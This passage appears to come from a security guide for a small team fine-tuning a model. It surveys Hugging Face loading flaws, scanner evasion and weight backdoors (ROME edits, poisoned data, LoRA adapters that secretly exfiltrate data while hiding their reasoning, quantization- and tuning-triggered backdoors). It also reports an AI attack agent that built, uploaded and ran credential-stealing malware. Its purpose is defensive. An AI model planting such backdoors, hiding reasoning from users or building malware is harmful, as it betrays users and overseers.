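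The kernels package, which fetches faster attention programs, is optional, but installing transformers with all its extras includes it. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in the 187 days before the fix, against about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. It argues that the attack's need for kernels concentrated the risk on valuable machines with graphics cards instead of reducing it. The risk may well have been concentrated, but the kernels figure still gives a better idea of how many systems were open to the attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security traces the code to 4.56.0.

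Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the report, but the release notes mentioned it in a single item among routine changes, and the public CVE record appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. In between, a team that delays updates unless an advisory explains the urgency had almost no way to know that this one was urgent. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

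The new version ignores two dangerous internal fields in config.json and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention programs from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because blocking specific fields works only if the developers foresee every dangerous one. That criticism seems right, although the `trust_remote_code` requirement would still stop an attacker who found another way to name a hostile attention program.

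CVE-2026-5241 let a repository override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting. The configuration for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, could contain its own value for that setting. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), transformers passed that value to a nested loading step even when the user had set it to False. Users could be affected without knowing what LightGlue was, because the library's automatic loader chooses the model type from the downloaded configuration.

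The severity of CVE-2026-80047 is disputed. Some versions of transformers saved a Python file from the repository before asking the user for consent. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns that the library might later run the saved file during a trusted load. Hugging Face replies that the file's location includes the full commit hash of its repository, so loading another model can't run it by accident. It rates the flaw 4.3 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates it 7.8. Hugging Face's explanation is specific, and the company has invited the finder to disprove it. Still, Python files saved without consent could complicate a later search for signs of an attack.

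The three diffusers flaws arose because the library checked for custom code while it downloaded a repository, but chose which code to import in a later step. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two cases in which the later step imported code that the check had missed. In the first, the user had named no custom code, and Python turned the empty value None into text, so the library looked for a file named None.py and ran it if it existed.

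The second case depends on timing. The library downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded everything else in a separate request. An attacker who could write to a popular repository might change it between the two requests, a gap that Zaban and Shani put at about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 people a day downloaded the repository for the first time, the attacker would catch, on average, one person in about 29 attempts. A user who specifies a full commit hash is safe from this, because both requests fetch the same version.

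OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* covers three further variants, in which the check looked at the wrong repository or never ran. Two of them affected models that the user had already downloaded, because opening a local folder skipped the download step, which included the check. Users might reasonably have thought that downloading a model first and loading it offline was more careful. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers runs the check when it imports the code.

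Zaban and Shani also found that transformers sometimes fetches a repository's Python files in a separate request after the user has consented, and may get a newer version than the one the user read. It prints a warning but still runs the code. Specifying the revision prevents this if the code is in the same repository as the model. The configuration can also refer to code in a different repository, and the loading function's `code_revision` setting specifies the revision of that code.

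### Loading scripts in datasets

Datasets used to carry the same risk. A dataset repository could include a Python loading script that Hugging Face's datasets library ran when someone loaded the data (trackr.live, *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*). Hugging Face first required users to consent to running the scripts, then dropped support for them in version 4.0 of the library, in July 2025. Some older datasets no longer load as a result, and online advice may be to install an earlier version, which restores support for the scripts. It is better to look for a copy of the data in Parquet, CSV or JSON, which hold only data.

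A plain data format doesn't protect against flaws in the software that processes it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs a July 2026 breach that began with a malicious dataset.

### Malicious repositories in 2026

In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Pluto Security, citing the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the repository contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. The attack required a user to run a script from the repository by hand, but it did not need a flaw in any library. The high download count did not mean the repository was safe, and it may have led more people to download it.

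In November an AI agent published credential-stealing models. The security company JFrog described the case on 24 November in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. A new account had uploaded a supposed tuned version of Llama 3.2 that same day. The model's configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template provided a third method of attack.

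The code collected environment variables and credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. On a network monitor, this would look much like ordinary use of the hub. Fourteen seconds after the code was uploaded, it ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. The leaked data showed that the machine was running ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its model. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the malware, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

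Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with Python files and no weights. A scanner for malicious pickles would find nothing in it, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Opening the first model with current versions of PyTorch and transformers and the default settings would not have run the code. PyTorch 2.6 blocks the pickles, transformers renders chat templates in a restricted environment, and the Python files needed `trust_remote_code=True`. The second model's code would have run only for users who turned that setting on.

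### Opening an unfamiliar repository

Before downloading a model, the pair can check its file list and config.json on the hub's website. Python files or an `auto_map` field mean the model may need remote code. Pluto Security also recommends searching configurations for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field behind CVE-2026-4372, which should not appear in a downloaded model. The download function accepts a list of file patterns, so the pair can fetch the safetensors, tokenizer and settings files and skip any pickles or scripts.

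If a model exists only as a pickle, the pair can open it once with weights-only loading, in a container with no network and no private data, and save the tensors as safetensors. The new file can't contain the pickle's instructions, and they never need to open the pickle again. If a model requires remote code, someone has to read that code, including anything it downloads, and then pin the commit they read. Few small teams can do this well for a large model, so it's usually easier to choose a base model that transformers supports natively.

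Even with these precautions, the pair should first load the model in the training container, before they add the emails. The transformers and diffusers flaws were all in software that careful users had good reason to trust, and the container would have limited the damage from each flaw even before anyone knew about it. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` after the download also stops Hugging Face's libraries from fetching more files. Hostile code can ignore that setting, so the pair should still disconnect the container from the network.

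## How well do scanners and restricted loaders catch harmful model files?

Restricted loaders blocked every harmful file in the main published comparison, but they also refused between a fifth and two fifths of the harmless ones. Scanners leave the user free to open any file, and their results vary much more. When one research team tested four common scanners on 133 risky functions, the best scanner missed 89%.

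### Three ways to check a file

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list. ModelScan, from Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has lists of both forbidden and safe functions and leaves the user to judge anything on neither list. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, reports everything outside a short approved list. No list of forbidden functions can be complete, because many ordinary library functions call a dangerous one internally.

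The second approach is a restricted loader. PyTorch's weights-only loader, for example, uses one approved list for all models. Kellas and colleagues built a loader called PickleBall that makes separate lists for each library. It starts from the class of model the user expects and searches the library's source code for the types of that class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, until it finds nothing new. For the 16 libraries they tested, this produced lists of 767 to 1,816 things a file may import and 61 to 64 functions it may call. If a file imports something not on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops only if the program tries to use it, so a model can still load if the missing item is, say, a leftover training setting.

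The third approach is to run the file in isolation and watch what it does. Loading a model normally involves a few predictable actions, such as reading the model file and reserving memory. If loading it also opens a network connection or reads an SSH key, something is wrong, whichever function did it. This works for any file format, but it runs any code in the file, so it needs a disposable machine or container.

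None of these methods looks for altered weights.

### What hubs run at upload

Hugging Face scans uploads with PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and it also searches for leaked credentials. It announced a further scanner, VirusTotal, in October 2025, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026). That paper describes Hugging Face's model scanners as static, meaning that they examine files without running them. The label on its website is the most severe result from any scanner. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) found no documented scanning at Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub or Keras Hub.

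### Results on known harmful files

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models and 84 harmful files. They counted a loader's refusal to open a harmless model as a false alarm.

| Tool | Approach | Harmful files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches loading for a few suspicious actions | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
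| PyTorch weights-only loader | One approved list | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Approved list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

These results probably overstate how well the scanners work. Earlier research scanners had found 82 of the 84 harmful files on Hugging Face, so the collection has almost no malware of a kind that scanners had never caught. Even so, five of the nine files that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list. ModelTracer looks for programs starting, network connections and changes to file permissions, so it missed files that only read or wrote data.

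All 95 models that the weights-only loader refused came from four libraries: flair for tagging text, PyAnnote for speech, and two versions of YOLO for recognising objects in images. The loader opened every model from the other twelve libraries, so its false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on which libraries the user works with. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would refuse.

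PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 flair models but only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO version, mainly because the YOLO models refer to the same classes by inconsistent names. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the code of five libraries by hand before their program could analyse it. An attacker might still do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits, though the researchers know of no such attack.

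### Files designed to get past scanners

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face repositories with harmful pickles that the hub had not marked as unsafe. It called the technique nullifAI. Each file opened a reverse shell to a fixed IP address. The files were PyTorch models in an unusual compression format, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. A screenshot described in heise online's *Hugging Face* shows that PickleScan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle, and that Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem.

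The pickles also contained an error soon after the harmful instructions. ReversingLabs made a similar broken file that only wrote some text to disk. PickleScan stopped at the error and did not report the dangerous function, but Python's loader ran the code before it reached the error.

The odd compression also prevented `torch.load` from opening the files normally. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a test of the method and reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in broken pickles. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots of the repositories that the files had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

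In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such gaps and found 22 ways in which five common machine-learning libraries can reach a pickle inside a model file, often through some form of archive or compression. For each way, they hid an obviously harmful command in the pickle and tested the file with PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online scanner. All four missed 19 of the 22. They also found nine kinds of error that could make a scanner stop early, seven of which worked against all four.

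Next, Liu and colleagues collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse from Python's standard library and three common packages, and put them in plain pickles that every scanner could read. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. These figures show what a skilled attacker could do, not the share of real malware that scanners miss. They did not measure the scanners' false alarms. Protect AI has since updated its scanner to cover some of the findings.

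In their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded 11 test files to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Six exploited new flaws they had found in Keras, a machine-learning library, and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share models made with the scikit-learn library. Keras and Skops files both describe the model in JSON. The loading software turns that description into Python objects, but it didn't properly check what the description could refer to. The developers have fixed all six flaws.

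| Test files | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers ran these tests several weeks after the flaws became public. The two harmful files labeled "Safe" were Skops files, a format that none of the scanners supported. Both false alarms came from harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer, which can hold custom code but did nothing in these models. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but a hub still shouldn't label a file "Safe" when no scanner can read its format.

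Such labels may matter because people seem to trust them. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. When the sample code turned on Keras's `safe_mode`, average comfort with loading a shared model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about harmful code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0, although it permits far less. The reassuring name `safe_mode` may explain some of the difference. Google's security team told the researchers that it does not consider `safe_mode` reliable enough to be a security boundary.

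Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the shares may not hold for other users.

### Watching a model load

Digregorio and colleagues (2026) built RE-MOAT, a tool that records the requests a program makes to Linux while it loads or runs a model. It compares these requests with a list of expected actions for that library and stage of use. To make the lists, they ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. The lists have only 4 to 21 entries, which supports their view that models behave much more predictably than ordinary programs.

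RE-MOAT detected all 31 of the team's test attacks, although its lists contain nothing specific to those attacks. The team then used it to load 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection showed that all of them were harmful. Having no false alarms among so many files is impressive, and no other tool has a comparable result. However, the team did not inspect the files that RE-MOAT passed, so nobody knows how many harmful ones it missed. They also excluded 10,815 files that needed extra software to run.

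RE-MOAT's score on the collection from Kellas and colleagues depends on what counts as harmful. Digregorio and colleagues first removed three harmful files that work only on Windows and corrected one wrong label. With the other labels unchanged, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 harmful files, or 26.2%. They then reclassified those 21 as harmless, mostly because 18 of them only print a message, and under the new labels RE-MOAT made no errors. Printing a message does no damage, but a user who finds unexplained code in a model has good reason to avoid that model, and a tool that only detects damage won't flag such code.

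Harmful code might also detect that it is being monitored and do nothing until later. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though its developers know of no model files that behave this way.

### Using a language model to judge the code

Some functions have both harmful and ordinary uses. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models use it to fetch part of a detection layer. A scanner that checks only names has to treat both uses alike.

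*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also examines how the file uses each function. It finds the pickle with the machine-learning library's own loader, which avoids many of the gaps that Liu and colleagues exploited. It then follows the pickle's instructions, but records any import or call outside an approved list instead of carrying it out. Finally, it uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps, together with the earlier steps they depend on, look like a normal part of rebuilding a model.

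The team tested it on 959 harmless and 92 harmful files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner managed to process.

| Scanner | Files processed (of 1,051) | Harmful files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

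DITTO's lead may be smaller on other files, because 715 of the 1,051 came from the team's own study of where existing scanners fail. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 for the figures above. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 harmful files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The 24 files demonstrated an attack without doing real damage, so the misses partly reflect the same disagreement about what counts as harmful.

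Qin and colleagues manually checked the 20 false alarms from three runs. In seven of them, the language model had described the file's behaviour as normal but then called the file malicious. An attacker could also hide text in a file to instruct the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO caught the one example of this that the team reports, but one example isn't enough to show that it would resist a determined attacker.

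### Why most alarms on a hub are false

If 5 of 3,273,389 repositories were harmful, a scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 32,700 false alarms. Only one alarm in roughly 6,500 would be real. The 1% is hypothetical, but three of the four scanners in the table above had higher false-positive rates. The figure of five comes from one scan, and there may be many more harmful repositories. Even with 500, only about one alarm in 66 would be real.

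Harmful files were more common in the RE-MOAT test, which covered only PyTorch and Keras formats. It found 23 harmful files among 77,974, or about one in 3,400. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 780 harmless files, or 34 for every harmful one.

Hugging Face also labels some harmless files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files with scan results, from popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected all 21 "unsafe" files, most of which were tuned YOLO models, and found nothing harmful.

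These odds are a bigger problem for a hub than for someone choosing a model. A hub that wants to remove malware has to sort through thousands of alarms, and if it blocked every flagged file, it would mostly block honest users' files. The pair need only one good base model, so if a scanner flags their first choice, they can usually pick another, even though the alarm was probably false. The danger for them is getting so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one.

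### Scanning pickles or giving them up

ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face chose to allow pickle files and make them as safe as possible, rather than ban them or do nothing. This lets people keep using their existing models, and list-based scanners catch much of the careless malware in a fraction of a second per file.

Banning pickle files would have broken a lot of existing work. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickles. About 21% offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Even PyTorch's stricter default, weights-only loading, breaks some models, so the flair library and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit turn it off. When Liu and colleagues reported two unsafe loading routes in NeMo, NVIDIA fixed one but postponed fixing the other for a year, saying that a fix would make the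 software unusable.

Scanning also causes compatibility problems. Developers have to update scanners for each new format and library, and until they do, harmful files can pass and harmless ones may get warnings that deter people from using them. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that list-based scanners will continue to lag behind attackers, who can keep finding functions and file layouts that the lists don't cover.

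Replacing pickle stops model files from running code only if the new format is simple enough. Keras and Skops both moved to JSON but still had flaws that let a file run code, because their files describe whole Python objects. Safetensors avoids this problem and has passed independent security audits. However, a model that the loading library doesn't support still needs separate Python files, which the user has to trust.

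Avoiding pickle seems to be getting easier. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44.9% from March 2025, which included older repositories, but it suggests that new projects use pickle much less.

People who tune language models are now better off refusing pickle files altogether. They would lose very little, because Llama 4, Qwen-3, DeepSeek-R1 and the pair's Granite model all come as safetensors. A team that works with YOLO or PyAnnote may not have that option. It can use a scanner to reject some files, but those that pass still belong in the isolated container.

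## Can the weights themselves be tampered with?

Yes, an attacker can edit the numbers in a finished file, train a hidden behaviour into a model, publish an adapter that carries one, or change values while the model is in the graphics card's memory. A scanner that looks for code will miss all four.

Tampering with weights is hard to detect. Weights contain no code for a scanner to find, and the safetensors loader checks only the file's format. Inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal tampering, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them too and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading 8.8 billion numbers. A change in memory is even harder to notice, since the file on disk stays the same.

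### Editing a finished file

It is possible to change a single fact in a model without training it again. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published research method, treats one of the model's matrices, W, as a lookup table. When the text mentions a certain subject, the matrix receives a vector k and returns Wk, which later layers use to continue the text. To make the matrix return a different vector v, the editor replaces W with

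W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes in proportion to uᵀx, so the editor picks u to keep this product small for ordinary text. The new matrix is the same size as the old one. The added part has rank 1, so it is a simpler change than the pair's rank-16 adapter.

In 2023, Mithril Security used the model-editing method ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name very close to the original developer's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, as an example of a tampered model that looked just like the real one.

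Edits can also plant behaviours. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that makes small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that an agent runs the attacker's command when a trigger appears. A backdoor presented at a November conference of OWASP (2026), a software-security foundation, consisted of only 136 kB of new weights between two layers of Cisco's 8-billion-weight security model.

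If the pair want an unmodified copy of Granite, comparing its hashes with those of IBM's files would expose any edit made after IBM published them. This comparison doesn't help when a model is supposed to differ from its original. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Most of these models come from individuals. A second, unannounced edit in one of them would not stand out, and even a proof that limits how far the weights have changed would not rule out a small one.

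### Backdoors learned in training

To train a backdoor into a model, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the reply they want. The other examples teach normal behaviour, so the model learns to act differently only when it sees the trigger. The attacker can do this to a base model before publishing it, or put the examples in a public dataset that other people train on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

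The examples don't need to contain anything harmful. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor trained on examples in which the reply is only a word of agreement, such as "Sure". After tuning, the trigger can make the model agree and then continue with harmful text of its own. If the pair added a public dataset with such examples to their emails, a search for offensive or dangerous replies wouldn't find them.

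In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models read far more clean text. The result concerned pretraining, the original training of a general model. It is a reason to wonder what got into a base model, but it gives no figure for fine-tuning. In the pair's few thousand emails, 250 bad examples would be a sizeable share.

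### What later fine-tuning does to a backdoor

The pair's own training would sometimes remove a backdoor in the base model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers many ordinary agent backdoors and finds that later fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others in place. In some cases it rerouted the behaviour instead of removing it.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning seems to depend largely on whether the new training data resembles the text that activates it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests this with two rounds of tuning that the attacker can't control. The first round uses clean examples of the task that carried the backdoor, classifying the sentiment of short texts, so it works directly against the backdoor. The second uses programming and mathematics. The pair's tuning would be closer to the second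 round, because they don't know what a trigger might look like and their emails are unlikely to resemble one.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data may do little to remove a backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that a base model's creator trains into it, so that a secret instruction makes the model reveal the data somebody else later uses to tune it. One to ten passes through the user's data did not weaken the backdoor. More passes made the stolen text match the originals better, because the model memorised more. The paper's explanation is that the secret instruction differs so much from the user's data that tuning hardly affects the model's response to it.

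This would be a serious problem for the pair because the attacker needs access to the tuned model, and publishing it gives everyone that access. Disconnecting the training container wouldn't help, since the customers' emails would be in the published weights.

Extra safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that Anthropic tried several kinds on deliberately backdoored models, and the backdoors survived. A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal signals during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved backdoor removal in the tested models, even when the trigger was unknown. However, a small team can't easily tell whether it has worked on a model whose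 trigger nobody has found.

### Harmful adapters

An adapter can add a backdoor to a clean base model. The base model's hashes and signature would still be correct because its files haven't changed.

Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces a demonstration by the group originsec on a single NVIDIA RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. The LoRA adapter makes the model transfer confidential data through a tool, reason about the transfer in output hidden from the user, and then write a normal reply. Red Hat used invented pharmaceutical data and a fake tool that only wrote to a local file. Red Hat sells the products it recommends as protection, but the demonstration doesn't depend on them.

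An attacker can also start from someone else's clean adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* presents an attack that needs none of the adapter's original training data. The attacker generates training examples by exploring what the adapter does, trains a poisoned version, and merges it with the clean one. A popular adapter could therefore reappear under another name with a backdoor, and still work as well as before on its usual task.

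What a backdoor can do depends on what the model is connected to. Red Hat's example needed a tool for sending data. If the pair's model only drafts replies and a person reads each one before sending it, a harmful adapter could insert a wrong link or bank account number, but it couldn't send anything itself.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks in which the user unknowingly activates the backdoor by quantizing or fine-tuning the model.

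The quantization attack relies on rounding. If a program rounds weights to the nearest tenth, 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker first trains a harmful model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour away while keeping the weights within those ranges. The full-precision model now behaves well, but rounding turns it back into something close to the harmful one.

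GGUF's popular k-quant formats made this harder. The quantiser divides weights into blocks of 256 and searches for scaling factors that minimise the rounding error, so changing one weight can affect how others are rounded. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) overcame this by estimating the ranges from the difference between each weight and its rounded version. The estimates don't have to be perfect, because the attack still works if most weights round as intended.

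They tested three models in nine GGUF formats. The table gives their results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, in a common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. They attacked a separate copy of the model for each of the three behaviours.

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
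| Ordinary requests refused with an excuse | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Replies that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| HumanEval programming score, insecure-code attack | 37.9 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| MMLU general-knowledge score, insecure-code attack | 65.9 | 65.7 | 64.6 |

Testing only the full-precision model would be misleading here, because at that precision the attacked model wrote safer code than the original. Ordinary benchmarks would raise little suspicion even after quantization, since a drop of about a point is common at 4 bits.

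An attacker can prepare one version of a model for all nine formats at once, without guessing which format people will use. Such a version still put the brand name in 77.1% of replies in Q4_K_M, and in between 23.9% and 85.9% of replies in the other formats. The attacker doesn't have to make the GGUF file, either. Volunteers often quantize popular models and upload the results, so a volunteer can publish the harmful version without knowing it.

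Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can push them out of the attacker's ranges. For Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security, while 0.001 began to damage the model. Qwen2.5 3B did best with 0.001. No general rule exists for choosing the amount, so a team would have to test the model at several noise levels. The pair's tuning also moves the weights slightly and might disrupt such an attack, but Egashira and colleagues didn't test this. It is safer for the pair to run the final checks on every quantized file they intend to publish.

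The same file can behave differently on different hardware because processors round long sums in slightly different ways. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) presents a model trained to exploit one such difference. Its weights did nothing unusual on an NVIDIA A100 but led to a shell command on a Mac. CertiK advises testing a model where it will actually run. The pair can test it on their own office's computers, but not on every computer that strangers will use.

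### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built base models that behaved normally until someone tuned them on harmless data. They call the attack FAB. It adjusts the weights θ to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = λ₁L_clean(θ) + λ₂L_bad(tune(θ)) + λ₃L_bad(θ + ε)

The first term keeps the published model close to a clean one. For the second, the attacker's program tunes a copy of the model for 50 steps on general instructions and measures how far the copy is from the unwanted behaviour. For the third, it adds random noise ε to the weights and measures the same thing, which helps the attack work with training data the attacker hasn't seen. The λs set the importance of each term.

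In one experiment, the unwanted behaviour was mentioning McDonald's. The researchers fine-tuned the attacked models for 2,000 steps on four public datasets, then counted the replies that mentioned McDonald's.

| Stage or tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
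| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Clean models tuned on the same data mentioned the brand in at most 0.1% of replies. Tuning on general instructions suppressed the behaviour, probably because it directly trained the models to answer such questions without advertising. In Llama 3.2 1B, the behaviour also lasted through much longer tuning. After 10,000 steps, it still appeared in 31.1% of replies when the tuning data was medical, 10.9% when it was programming and 8.2% when it was mathematics.

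Another version of the attack removed the safeguards of Llama 3.2 3B. Before tuning, the attacked model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the original. After tuning, it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, depending on the data, compared with 11.0% to 42.7% for a clean model tuned the same way. The clean model also complied more often after tuning, so harmless tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attacker.

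Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell more in these experiments than in the GGUF attack. The attacked Phi-2 scored 35.4 on MMLU, against 39.9 for the clean version, and the safeguards attack lowered Llama 3.2 3B's HumanEval score by about a quarter, from 56.7 to 42.7. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as small. Someone who compared the model with the original might still notice the drop, but this comparison isn't possible for a new model with no published original.

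The most useful result for the pair is that the attack was much weaker when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. With an adapter, the brand appeared in only 8.8% of replies after tuning on the medical data, 3.6% for mathematics and 0.2% for programming. The averages for full training were 43.6%, 26.1% and 12.7%. Despite this drop, the paper counts the adapter result as evidence that the attack is robust. Other settings mattered as much. With full training on the medical data, doubling the learning rate reduced the figure from 43.6% to 0.6%. The attack worked best with settings close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training loop, and many people use those defaults.

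The largest model tested had 3 billion weights, because the repeated simulated tuning takes a lot of computing power. An 8-billion-weight model may also be vulnerable, since a well-funded attacker could pay for the extra computing. Safety tests of a base model don't show that the tuned model is safe. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so the pair could test an early checkpoint on questions unrelated to their emails and stop tuning if the answers looked odd.

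### Changing weights in memory

A hostile program already running on the workstation can change the model after it has loaded. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this with a malicious Python module that applied a ROME edit to weights in the graphics card's memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools miss the attack if they watch only the main processor. Their company sells a monitor for graphics cards, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but the attack is plausible because any package in the training program can write to the program's weights.

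Restarting the program would reload the correct values from disk. The damage lasts only if the software saves the altered values, for example when the pair merge their adapter and write out the full model. This is another reason to merge in a clean environment, starting from freshly checked files.

Researchers have also changed weights without writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows that the hardware regularly refreshes. If a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, charge can leak from nearby rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back, an effect called Rowhammer. This had been a known problem in ordinary computer memory for about a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's 48 GB RTX A6000 for workstations.

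Researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. A 16-bit FP16 number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Changing the top exponent bit of 0.01 from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, to about 655, and one weight that large can outweigh everything else in its layer.

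The tests used five image-recognition models and no language models. Flipping one top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%, while flips in the less important digits had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but about eight attempts were usually enough. Granite's BF16 numbers have a longer exponent with its top bit in the same position, so the same flip would increase a small weight even more.

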